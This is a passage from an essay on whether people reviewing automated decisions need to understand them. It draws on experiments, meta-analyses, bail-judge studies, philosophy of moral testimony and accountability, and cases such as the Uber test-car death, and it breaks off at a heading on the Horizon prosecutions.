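The researchers suspected that the display gave people too much to look at. In their fourth experiment, they told some participants in writing that the apartment had a strange layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who later saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than participants who saw them in the first two experiments. Making people answer first is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes them think before they see the machine's advice.

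The participants understood the model's arithmetic, but the error came from something the arithmetic left out. To notice it, they had to know that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment, and to realise that the model did not account for this. Similarly, a display of every weight in the system might distract the benefits officer from the payslips, while she would learn where to look from a note that the system handles back pay badly. So the experiments are strong evidence against explaining a system's inner workings to reviewers as a general remedy. They are weaker evidence against teaching reviewers the system's limits, which nobody tried, though the text about the strange layout partly did this. That text also supports the cost view, because a simple program could produce it by comparing the number of bathrooms with the number of bedrooms.

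### When checking is cheap

People might ignore explanations because checking them is as much work as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to pick a maze's true exit from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured *overreliance*, the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted.

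In some conditions, the AI also highlighted its route, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. Showing the route made no difference to overreliance in small mazes, because people could easily solve those themselves, and it had no clear effect in medium mazes. In large mazes, 50 squares on each side, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. This fits the theory's prediction, since following a line is much quicker than solving the maze.

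The format also mattered. Writing the route out as a list of moves ("left, up, right") did not reduce overreliance, even though the list contained the same information. When the researchers turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, but only fifteen people saw that version. In another study, people relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

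These results explain some of the earlier failures. A highlighted word in a beer review gives a reader little to check, and someone still has to read the whole review to find out if the word is misleading. But anyone can see when a route through a maze crosses a wall and is therefore wrong. The benefits office could lower *c* and raise *h* in the same way, by having the system show the March total next to the payslip that produced it, with the dates of the work.

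However, it would help only an officer who knows what the dates mean. Participants in the maze studies already understood mazes, so they lacked only an easy way to apply what they knew. The studies therefore show that understanding becomes useful when checking takes little effort, but not how much understanding a harder subject would require. Few real decisions have errors as visible as a line through a maze wall, and in most of them the correct answer is open to dispute.

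Paying people for accuracy worked in the maze, but making them responsible for the decision did not lead them to check more or choose better in a hiring experiment. *Check the box!* reports how people in that experiment used an AI dashboard to choose applicants. Those who spent less time and opened fewer pages picked fewer of the correct applicants. Telling people about the system's errors made them check somewhat more and feel better about their decisions, but the decisions were no more accurate. An office that simply adds a signature to each file may therefore get no more checking and catch no more errors.

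### Whether the reviewer knows more than the system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. To compare different tasks, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups as a multiple of how much individual results vary. On average, people with AI had better measured results than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse results than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

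The average covers two kinds of task with opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example of each from a single set of experiments with the same design, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone.

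Vaccaro and colleagues think this happens because people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine and when to trust themselves. If they are right, this is the best experimental support for the claim that catching errors takes understanding, specifically understanding of the subject, since explanations from the AI made no significant difference across the experiments. But the support is indirect, because being good at identifying birds may have more to do with a trained eye than with understanding how one thing depends on another, and the experiments did not randomly assign people to be good at it.

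The finding gives less support to the safeguard argument as systems improve, because people will be better than the system at fewer tasks. A weaker reviewer can still help if her mistakes differ from the system's, as Bansal and colleagues point out. The officer may be worse than the software at adding up wages and still notice things about a family that play no part in the software's calculations. But she has to know which of her disagreements with the software to act on, which the people looking for fake reviews could not do.

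A newer analysis covers experiments with *generative AI*, the kind that writes text or makes images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search the literature, select the studies and extract the numbers. The agents found 420 papers with 1,955 comparisons, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second number comes from only 171 comparisons because few researchers had tested the AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed the eight most unusual experiments, it shrank to −0.20.

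In these newer experiments, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation, an apparent reversal of the 2024 result. This doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors, because if the AI is usually right, an explanation that makes people agree with it more will also make them more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues present the finding as exploratory and warn that other features of the experiments may account for it. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so mistakes by the AI agents may remain.

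In both analyses, the more promising results involved dividing the work. In the newer one, combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task than when both worked on all of it. Only three experiments in the older analysis had divided the work in advance, which is too few to settle the question. In the benefits office, officers would handle the files with irregular wages and the software would handle the rest, a division that also follows from the formula.

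Recent medical trials are consistent with both analyses, and they are a harder test than beer reviews because the reviewers are doctors who understand medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from language models, summarises several of them. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did very well alone. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues on how to treat patients, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) gave doctors the AI's opinion either first or second. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone.

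In another trial in the same summary, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians recommendations from a systematically biased AI. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and pictures showing what the AI had based its recommendations on did not remove the harm. So even professionals who understand a subject do not reliably correct an AI's errors. However, all of these doctors worked on written cases or in other test conditions, and GPT-4 is several generations old. Stronger models will make fewer mistakes, but trials of older models can't show whether the remaining mistakes are easier or harder to spot.

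Doctors have more time to learn how a tool behaves at work than in a trial. Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina studied radiologists at a large American hospital in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). Three departments used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and the age of children's bones. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first impressions and came without explanations, which left the radiologists less certain. Radiologists in only one department regularly used the AI's results in their final judgments. They put effort into working out how those results related to what they had seen themselves. Radiologists in the other two departments did not, and the AI's results did not affect their decisions.

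The radiologists who ignored the tools had the opposite problem from automation bias. Experts who can't see the basis for an output may discard it, and the hospital then pays for both the tool and the expert but gets only the expert's judgment. Lebovitz and colleagues observed how people worked and did not establish which department made more accurate diagnoses. Still, their study is a useful correction to the experiments, in which participants receive understanding on a screen. The radiologists who used their tool had to work for that understanding case by case, which took time that a manager might have wanted to cut.

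### Ben Green's objection

Many laws rely on reviewers to catch errors. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to depart from a system's advice, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. Policies in the last group generally expect reviewers to have the power to override the system, to understand how it works and to avoid depending on it. Green found that none of the policies defines what makes oversight meaningful. He argues that all of them assume people can catch a system's errors, and that people mostly cannot.

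His evidence goes beyond laboratory tasks. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often do the opposite and overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and they tend to do this more often to Black defendants. In the formula, *f* represents overrides like these. In the example with a 2% error rate, an officer who overrode 5% of correct recommendations instead of 1% would reduce the gain from about 80 per case to about 2.

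Green thinks that such policies make matters worse. An agency can adopt a poor system on the assumption that a person will catch its errors, then blame that person when something goes wrong, even though they had little power over the system's design. He says that if an algorithm is so unreliable that officials must keep overriding it, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

A defender of the safeguard argument can reply that Green has described oversight without understanding. Police officers who greatly overestimate a system's accuracy do not know its limits. Most participants in the experiments on explanations were members of the public who had known the system for only a few minutes, and seeing a highlighted phrase does not give someone a grasp of the subject. Green himself cites a case that supports this reply, in which staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of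 the errors made by a tool for screening reports of child neglect. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* similarly calls human oversight a necessary safeguard but warns that it risks being an illusion of control unless policymakers specify the conditions that make it work.

The reply that reviewers who miss errors did not really understand fits much of the evidence but not all of it. The judges understood criminal cases, and the doctors in Jabbour's trial understood medicine. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how well people could predict the model's output, and the people who did this best were no better at correcting its largest mistake. A defender also can't treat every failure of review as proof that the reviewer did not really understand, because then no result could count against the argument. To test the argument, researchers would have to measure understanding separately and see whether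 people who understand more catch more errors.

Green's own proposal would require agencies to do something like this. He wants them to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to produce evidence that any human oversight they plan will work, before the public reviews and approves the plan. Langer and colleagues likewise suggest measuring how often reviewers detect and override erroneous outputs. In the example with a 2% error rate, the benefits office would have to show that officers correct more than about one error in five. If they correct fewer, the office should find out which of the four steps they fail at before giving them more time to read.

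## Judgment when the system's output does not settle the matter

An officer who finds a payroll mistake only has to correct it. But suppose the benefits rule counts wages in the month they arrive, regardless of when the parent earned them. The software is then correct that the mother's income went over the limit in March, and it recommends stopping her payment, as the office designed it to. The officer may still think stopping the payment would be wrong, because the back pay went straight to debts the family ran up while the wages were late.

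A system can work as designed and still be a poor guide. The case may be one that the people who wrote the rule never considered, such as one involving late wages. Values may conflict, since treating all families alike can leave some children short of food. Or the goal may be mistaken. If the office asked its supplier to minimise overpayments and never mentioned underpayments, the software could meet its target by stopping payments to families who need them. Testing the software's output against the rule or the target will not reveal any of these problems.

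### Deciding, choosing and reckoning

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum separated deciding from choosing. Deciding is a kind of calculation that a programmer can automate, because a procedure can produce the answer once it has a goal and a way to weigh the options. Choosing depends on what a person values, including which goals they think worth pursuing, and it often means comparing things that have no common unit. Software can decide that a family is over an income limit, but a person chose that limit, and an officer who asks for an exemption is also choosing.

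Weizenbaum was arguing partly with John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question. He believed people should not let a computer decide legal cases even if it could, because it has not lived a human life and human concerns would be alien to it.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew a similar distinction between *reckoning*, the calculation at which computers excel, and *judgment*, dispassionate deliberation that is grounded in ethical commitment and suits the situation. A reckoning system manipulates representations of the world but has no stake in whether they are accurate. A person with judgment knows that the file is about a real family, and she stops relying on it when it doesn't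 match the family's circumstances. Smith did not rule out machines with judgment, but he claimed that neither the AI of the time nor any proposal he knew of would produce them.

Smith's version is more informative about understanding than Weizenbaum's. The officer can't notice that "March income" is a bad description of a family's circumstances without knowing something about those circumstances that is not in the category. But neither distinction shows that the officer must be the one who exercises judgment. Legislators exercise it when they choose income limits, and they do so without reading individual case files. A manager who holds the cost view could agree with Weizenbaum entirely and still conclude that people should set the goals carefully once, then leave the software to apply them.

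Both men also describe judgment at its best, but a tired officer with 300 files to clear may, like the software, not care about the family. A current language model can list sensible reasons for and against counting back pay. Smith would call that reckoning, and he may be right, but the family might reasonably prefer it to poor judgment from an officer.

### Taking someone's word for what is right

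Suppose someone wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat. Hills (2013) points out in *Moral Testimony* that nobody objects if this person trusts a friend about whether animals can suffer. It seems stranger to ask the friend whether eating meat is permissible and simply act on the answer. Hills considers two reasons this might be wrong. Perhaps people ought to gain and use their own moral understanding, or relying on others may damage their character.

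Moral understanding, on her account, consists of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is right can follow an explanation of it, give one herself, and work out what to do when the reasons change. A supervisor might tell two officers to continue payments to families who receive back pay. One officer merely accepts this, while the other understands that back pay replaces income the family went without earlier. When the next file contains a one-off bonus, the first officer cannot tell whether the advice covers it. The second can see that the supervisor's reason does not apply, because the bonus does not replace income the family went without.

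This is a practical reason to want officers who understand the rule, but Hills's own case rests more on virtue. Altepeter's *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* traces that case to Aristotle and quotes Hills's description of the virtuous person as "her own moral compass", rather than someone who only has access to one. An office can't easily justify twenty minutes per file on the grounds of the officer's virtue, because the mother needs a good decision and the officer's character is probably not her main concern.

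A philosophy blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), grants that accepting someone's word gives a person knowledge at best, and that understanding is worth more. But it argues that following reliable moral advice may be less than ideal without being bad, and that nobody is better off for ignoring it. This seems right for the benefits office. If a panel of experienced caseworkers gives better advice than an officer's own reflection, an officer who ignores it for the sake of her moral development leaves the families worse off.

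Others argue that advice can pass on understanding. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes deferring to someone from a cooperative exchange, and argues that an exchange can be a source of moral understanding. If so, the second officer may have learned the reason for the back-pay policy from a five-minute conversation. Hills's remaining point is that people need to grasp reasons to extend them to new cases. How much this matters depends on how often new cases come up and whether anyone is available to ask.

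### Having ideas about what comes next

Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion, wants people to understand automated work for a different reason. In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, a talk to software engineers, Litt (2026) said that many people, even some who favour understanding, are slightly wrong to justify it by the need to check what an AI agent has done. Checking ends in approval or rejection, and agents are getting better at checking their own work.

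Litt argues that people should understand a system so that they can participate in the work on it. A project takes many rounds of work with an agent, and each round starts from somebody's idea about what to change. People need a rich set of concepts for thinking about the system to come up with such ideas. The programmer Willison (2026), who heard the talk, summarised the standard as understanding code deeply enough to participate further with the model. Litt's argument resembles the computer scientist Peter Naur's older view that a program is partly a theory in its programmers' heads.

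This argument, unlike the one about catching errors, would still apply if the software never made a mistake. An officer who has read many files may notice that one month is too short a period for measuring irregular wages and suggest averaging over three. Someone who has only clicked "approve" is unlikely to think of this. But reading a few dozen files chosen at random might prompt the same idea, so the argument supports reading some files closely much more than reading them all.

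Litt relies on his own experience and does not compare projects in which people understood the code with projects in which they did not. He also assumes, without giving a reason, that people will keep supplying the ideas. If agents can learn to check their work, they may also learn to propose the next change. A person would then have to judge which proposals serve the project's purpose. That is a choice in Weizenbaum's sense, and it may require less knowledge of the code than Litt wants people to have.

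He makes a better case that understanding could take less time and effort. When an agent wrote a script to move his website to an unfamiliar framework, he could say only that it looked about right. He then had the agent build an interface that let him carry out the move himself, one step at a time, with the old and new sites side by side. He says this gave him much the same understanding as doing the work by hand, and much faster. If benefits officers could learn from a file that way in three minutes, the manager's objection to the twenty minutes would lose most of its force.

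### Why simple formulas often win

Psychologists were testing expert judgment before computers were common, and their results give reason to be cautious about relying on it. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining facts about a person to predict, say, whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. In *clinical* prediction, an expert weighs the facts in their head, while in *statistical* prediction, a formula combines them with fixed weights. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two, and the formula did at least as well as the expert in every one. A review of his work half a century later, *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), concluded that his finding had held up.

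William Grove and colleagues tested it on a larger scale in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies and experts in 6 to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. Experience did not close the gap, and experts did relatively worse when they had information from interviews, which gives reason to doubt that the officer would judge better after talking to the mother.

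People are inconsistent in their judgments. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use *noise* to mean unwanted variation in judgments that should be the same. They asked underwriters at an insurance company to price identical cases. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

Noise adds to error in a simple way. If *bias* is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the judgments around their own average, then

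*mean squared error = bias² + noise²*

Suppose officers' estimates of a family's monthly needs are 30 too low on average, and their estimates for the same family vary with a standard deviation of 40. The mean squared error is 900 + 1,600 = 2,500. A formula that reproduced the officers' average estimate, including its bias, would remove the variation and reduce the mean squared error to 900. That is a reduction of nearly two thirds, using no information beyond what the officers already had.

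The equation measures errors against a correct answer, and the question of back pay may not have one. Two officers can agree on every fact about the family and still reach different decisions because one gives more weight to hardship and the other to equal treatment. This doesn't justify leaving the decision to each officer, because a family's income should not depend on who opens the file. A disagreement about values is a reason for the office to settle the policy for everyone. But applying a formula consistently doesn't justify it if its goal is wrong, since it will be wrong about every family in the same way.

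### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday. Someone then learns that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast that won't fit in a cinema seat. She should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for a statistician to have given them a weight, but this one is certain and its effect is plain. To use this fact, she has to understand why a hip cast would keep him from going. She also has to know that the formula took no account of the leg, but she doesn't need to know how it arrived at 90%.

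Meehl did not think experts should have a general licence to override formulas. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions, and so make more wrong corrections than right ones. Whether a right to override helps therefore depends on how well people can recognise real exceptions.

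### Judges who overrode a bail algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who decided which defendants to release before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age and previous arrests, and recommended release or detention. The judges also saw a report containing facts the algorithm did not use, including details of the charge and warnings from a pretrial officer. They could overrule the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

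Counting the judges' mistakes is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. To address this, the economists used the court's shift system, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some judges released far more than others. The economists extended the trend across judges to the point where everyone goes free, which let them estimate how often all defendants below a given risk score would have missed court or been arrested again. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look unskilled.

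About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have alone. On average, their overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Around 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although that estimate is less precise. The 10% who did not do worse than the algorithm did better. Angelova and colleagues' journal version (2025) gives the same 90% figure. When the economists compared the judges with a more sophisticated algorithm, the share who did worse rose to 95%.

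The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so they were not better simply because they followed it more. Experience, gender, politics and a law degree made no significant difference, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. Both groups treated the facts that the algorithm used in much the same way, which suggests that they differed in how they used other information.

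The weaker judges were more reluctant to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They gave too little weight to the pretrial officers' warnings, which did predict it. After an unrelated defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next few shifts, while the better judges' rates hardly changed. In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, and in court they more often attached conditions such as addiction treatment.

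The better judges may have understood what makes people miss court, but Angelova and colleagues call the evidence for this suggestive, and they did not measure anyone's understanding. Their "high-skill" group is also broader than the 10% who beat the algorithm, because it includes every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse was below 90%. A defender of the safeguard argument can add that these judges had discretion but little time to understand anyone, since they usually decided from the report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

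The study tests only one part of judgment. The law gave these judges a single goal in choosing whom to detain, to prevent misconduct before trial, so their task was mostly prediction. Angelova and colleagues contrast this with sentencing, where judges may pursue several goals and a lower rate of reoffending would not prove that a sentence was better. The results are strong evidence against letting most people overrule a good prediction on a hunch, but the study did not test whether the goal was right.

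### When a right to override is worth having

The invented figures used earlier to value a review also show how strong a piece of evidence an unusual fact must be to justify overriding a recommendation to stop a payment. Wrongly stopping a payment does 10,000 worth of harm and wrongly continuing one does 2,000, so the officer should continue the payment if there is more than a one-in-six chance that stopping it is wrong. When 2% of recommendations are wrong, the odds of a mistake are 1 to 49 before she notices anything unusual, and they must rise to at least 1 to 5 to justify continuing the payment. The unusual fact must therefore be about ten times as common in files where the recommendation is wrong as in files where it is right. If the system improves so that only 0.2% of recommendations are wrong, the fact must be about a hundred times as common.

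A payslip marked "arrears" might pass that test, but a missing telephone number would not. To tell them apart, the officer must understand how the fact bears on the outcome and know whether the software has already allowed for it. If the software already spreads back pay over earlier months, correcting for it again would create an error. She also needs some idea of how often the same fact appears in files where the recommendation is right. Individual officers rarely learn this on their own, and bail judges can't learn it from the people they detain. The office can help by recording the reason for every override and checking later how each one turned out.

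Such records could also show which officers should have more freedom. Angelova and colleagues suggest learning from the most skilled judges and, where that fails, constraining the least skilled. This takes a lot of data, since even their estimates were mostly too imprecise to grade individual judges.

A track record of accurate predictions can't settle whether the officer should override a recommendation because the rule itself seems wrong. She has to understand what the rule is for, what stopping the payment would do to this family, and which other families are in the same position. She should then be able to delay the stop and refer the question to someone who can change the rule. If she is mistaken, a delay is easy to reverse, unlike an eviction. If she is right about back pay, every family with late wages should benefit, including those whose files went to other officers.

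People must also be able to override the system without taking on too much personal risk. Using a natural experiment, Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommending leniency made bail judges 30 to 40% more likely to be lenient in marginal cases. Her results are consistent with the recommendation changing the consequences a judge faces for a decision, perhaps because a judge who follows it can point to it if the defendant reoffends. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in misconduct. Their understanding of bail presumably did not change with the election. An officer who expects to take the blame alone for an override may likewise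 approve the system's decision to stop a payment, even when she has good reason to think it is wrong.

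## Whether a person can answer for a decision they do not understand

The benefits officer who approves stopping a payment may later have to defend that decision. Suppose the mother appeals, and a tribunal asks the officer why the office stopped the payment. If the officer clicked "approve" without reading the file, she can truthfully say only that the system recommended it. Whether that answer is good enough depends on what accountability requires and on whether anyone else can give a better one.

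### What an account has to include

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relation between an *actor*, who gives an account, and a *forum*, which can question and judge that account, with possible consequences for the actor. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. People also use "accountability" as a general word for good government, but Bovens prefers the narrow definition because it lets an observer check whether anyone is holding an official to account.

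Giving an account usually has three stages: informing the forum, answering its questions and receiving its judgement. An officer who says "The system recommended it" only partly completes the first stage. She has truthfully reported what she did, but she hasn't explained the high March figure or justified stopping the payment. At the second stage, a tribunal member might ask whether the result would have been the same if the employer had paid the wages on time, and she can't answer without understanding how the decision depended on the pay date. The third stage can go ahead without her help, since the tribunal can restore the payment and the office can discipline her, but the tribunal would be judging the decision without having heard the reasons for it.

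A doctor who does not know the chemistry of a blood test can still cite it to justify a prescription, because she knows when its results are misleading and someone at the laboratory can explain the rest. Similarly, the officer could say that the system is right 98% of the time, if somebody has checked. This would help justify relying on the system, but it would not explain the decision about this family. An organisation can also be the actor, so the office could send a payroll specialist to the tribunal in her place. Accountability therefore requires that the forum can question someone who understands the decision, but that person need not be the one who approved it.

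Publishing information about a system is not enough because, as Bovens points out, transparency does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine that information. Publication may not help the people affected either. Canada's immigration department published an assessment of software that sorts visitor-visa applications by risk. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared that assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency and safeguards, but applicants struggled to understand decisions and tried to work out the criteria by comparing their experiences. Applicants who post on Reddit may be more confused or dissatisfied than others, so the study can't show how common the problem is.

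### Matthias and the responsibility gap

A forum can hold someone to account even when it would be unfair to blame them. Most philosophers who write about moral responsibility accept two conditions for fair blame. The *control condition* is that the person could choose what to do and act on that choice. The *knowledge condition* is that she knew, or was in a position to know, what she was doing and what would probably follow. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the knowledge condition with someone who turns on a light and, through an unforeseeable combination of circumstances, electrocutes her neighbour. She caused the harm but is not directly responsible for it.

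Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), applies both conditions to machines that learn. With an ordinary device, the manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the device will do. If someone burns down his house while using a candle in the usual way, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This does not work for a learning machine, because its behaviour keeps changing after the sale. In one hypothetical case, a lift that adapts to the traffic in a building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the lift had changed its own settings in use. Such machines learn by trial and error, so some mistakes are normal. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control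 to be fairly held responsible, and he calls this the *responsibility gap*.

Matthias's argument works better for single events than for kinds of event. The manufacturer can't predict which passenger will be stranded, but it can measure how often passengers wait half an hour, decide whether that is acceptable and fit an override. Matthias dismisses statistics in a footnote. He says that even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, this does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors, so it does not answer the question of responsibility. But whether the manufacturer was reasonable to sell the lift depends heavily on its error rate. A known error rate can also support blame. A benefits office that knew one in ten of its stopped payments was a mistake could hardly claim that any particular mistake was unforeseeable.

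### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the conditions for responsibility are nearly the same as those for effective oversight. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can do this reliably only if some available action would prevent the harm (*causal power*), she knows that the harm is coming and which action would prevent it (*epistemic access*), she is able to carry out that action (*self-control*), and she wants to (*fitting intentions*). They define a morally responsible person as one who meets the first three conditions, so a reviewer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions.

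An officer in the benefits office lacks causal power if the software doesn't apply her overrides, and she lacks epistemic access if she can't see the payslips. She may lack self-control if she is too exhausted to concentrate, and she may lack fitting intentions if her bonus depends on how many payments she stops.

If this account is right, it helps the safeguard argument, because an office that made it fair to blame its officers would also have done most of what is needed to make them useful. But the equivalence depends on a definition of responsibility that Sterz and colleagues adapt from earlier work and do not defend at length, and it handles two kinds of case less well.

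In the first case, an officer chooses never to open a file. She does not know about the mistake in the March figure, so by the definition she is not responsible for failing to correct it, yet most people would blame her. A defender of the definition could reply that she is responsible for not reading the files, because she knew she was not reading them and could have done so. This reply is reasonable, but it means an office can have someone to blame for an error without ever having had effective oversight.

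In the second, a factory attendant is told to press a red button whenever a warning light comes on. She knows that the light means danger and that the button will stop it, so she meets the knowledge condition and can be fully responsible for pressing the button, even if she has no idea what the light detects. The knowledge condition can therefore require much less than understanding. If an alarm in the benefits office reliably identified the wrong files and gave the correct figures, an officer could be both responsible and effective without understanding payroll. The safeguard argument therefore also depends on the claim that no such alarm exists for many of the errors that matter. It could also appeal to accountability, because the tribunal will expect the officer to explain more than that the alarm went off.

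Sterz and colleagues add that accountability can improve or weaken oversight. An officer who expects to explain herself may read more carefully. But if she has to file a report after every override and can't put her doubts into words, she may approve a recommendation she suspects is wrong.

### Giving reasons for a decision

Baum and colleagues argue more directly that responsibility requires explanations. In their example, Herbert is a human resources manager whose company uses software to rank job applicants. The software ranks an applicant named April last, possibly because she is a Black woman. If the company rejects her automatically, she may have nobody to blame.

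They give two reasons to avoid this. A manager who expects blame for bad decisions is likely to decide more carefully. And unlike someone harmed by a natural disaster, April was harmed by a system that people built and used, so she ought to be able to demand that a responsible person admit the wrong and apologise.

April could try blaming the developers or whoever bought the software. Baum and colleagues think this will often fail because of the *problem of many hands*, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed to a harm. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen this ranking. Even the least biased system anyone could build might be biased in rare cases, and then its developers would have done nothing wrong. So Baum and colleagues want a person to make the final decision. But if Herbert sees only the ranking, he knows he is rejecting April and may not know he is discriminating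 against her. He needs an explanation of the ranking, and they think the best kind gives reasons for the recommendation. Schmidt, one of the four philosophers, says in *That wasn't me!* that recruiters who follow a recommendation after seeing such an explanation understand the moral significance of their decision, and "we can hold them accountable for it."

An explanation can make Herbert easier to blame without making him better at noticing discrimination. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI even when it was wrong. If Herbert reads a plausible reason and rejects April, being able to blame him doesn't get her the job. The explanation must also be accurate. If the software cites her lack of experience when her postcode actually lowered her score, Herbert is no better informed.

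Baum and colleagues accept that it may be right to have no responsible person when the stakes are low, as with film recommendations, or when a person would have no time to take in an explanation, as in a self-driving car that is clearly safer than human drivers. They also allow that compensation may sometimes make up for having nobody to blame. These exceptions are close to the cost view, since they weigh responsibility against results.

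### The moral crumple zone

Appointing a person to answer for a system can also be unfair to that person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. This protects the system's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. News coverage blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, which the operators needed to know, and managers had ignored filters that kept clogging.

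Elish begins her article with a more recent death. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel and was supposed to take over in an emergency. US federal investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The investigators also found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone. They named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

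An Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have watched the road and braked. But of all the people who had made the crash more likely, only she was convicted of a crime, and she was an employee with no say over the software, the brakes or the size of the crew. Baum and colleagues mention the same crash and call the operator the most obvious candidate for responsibility, though not the only one. They see an advantage in having a person whom everyone can identify, but Elish shows how that person can distract attention from everyone else. More understanding would have helped only a little. Vasquez might have been more alert if she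 had known how badly the software handled pedestrians, but she still could not have redesigned it.

### The Horizon prosecutions

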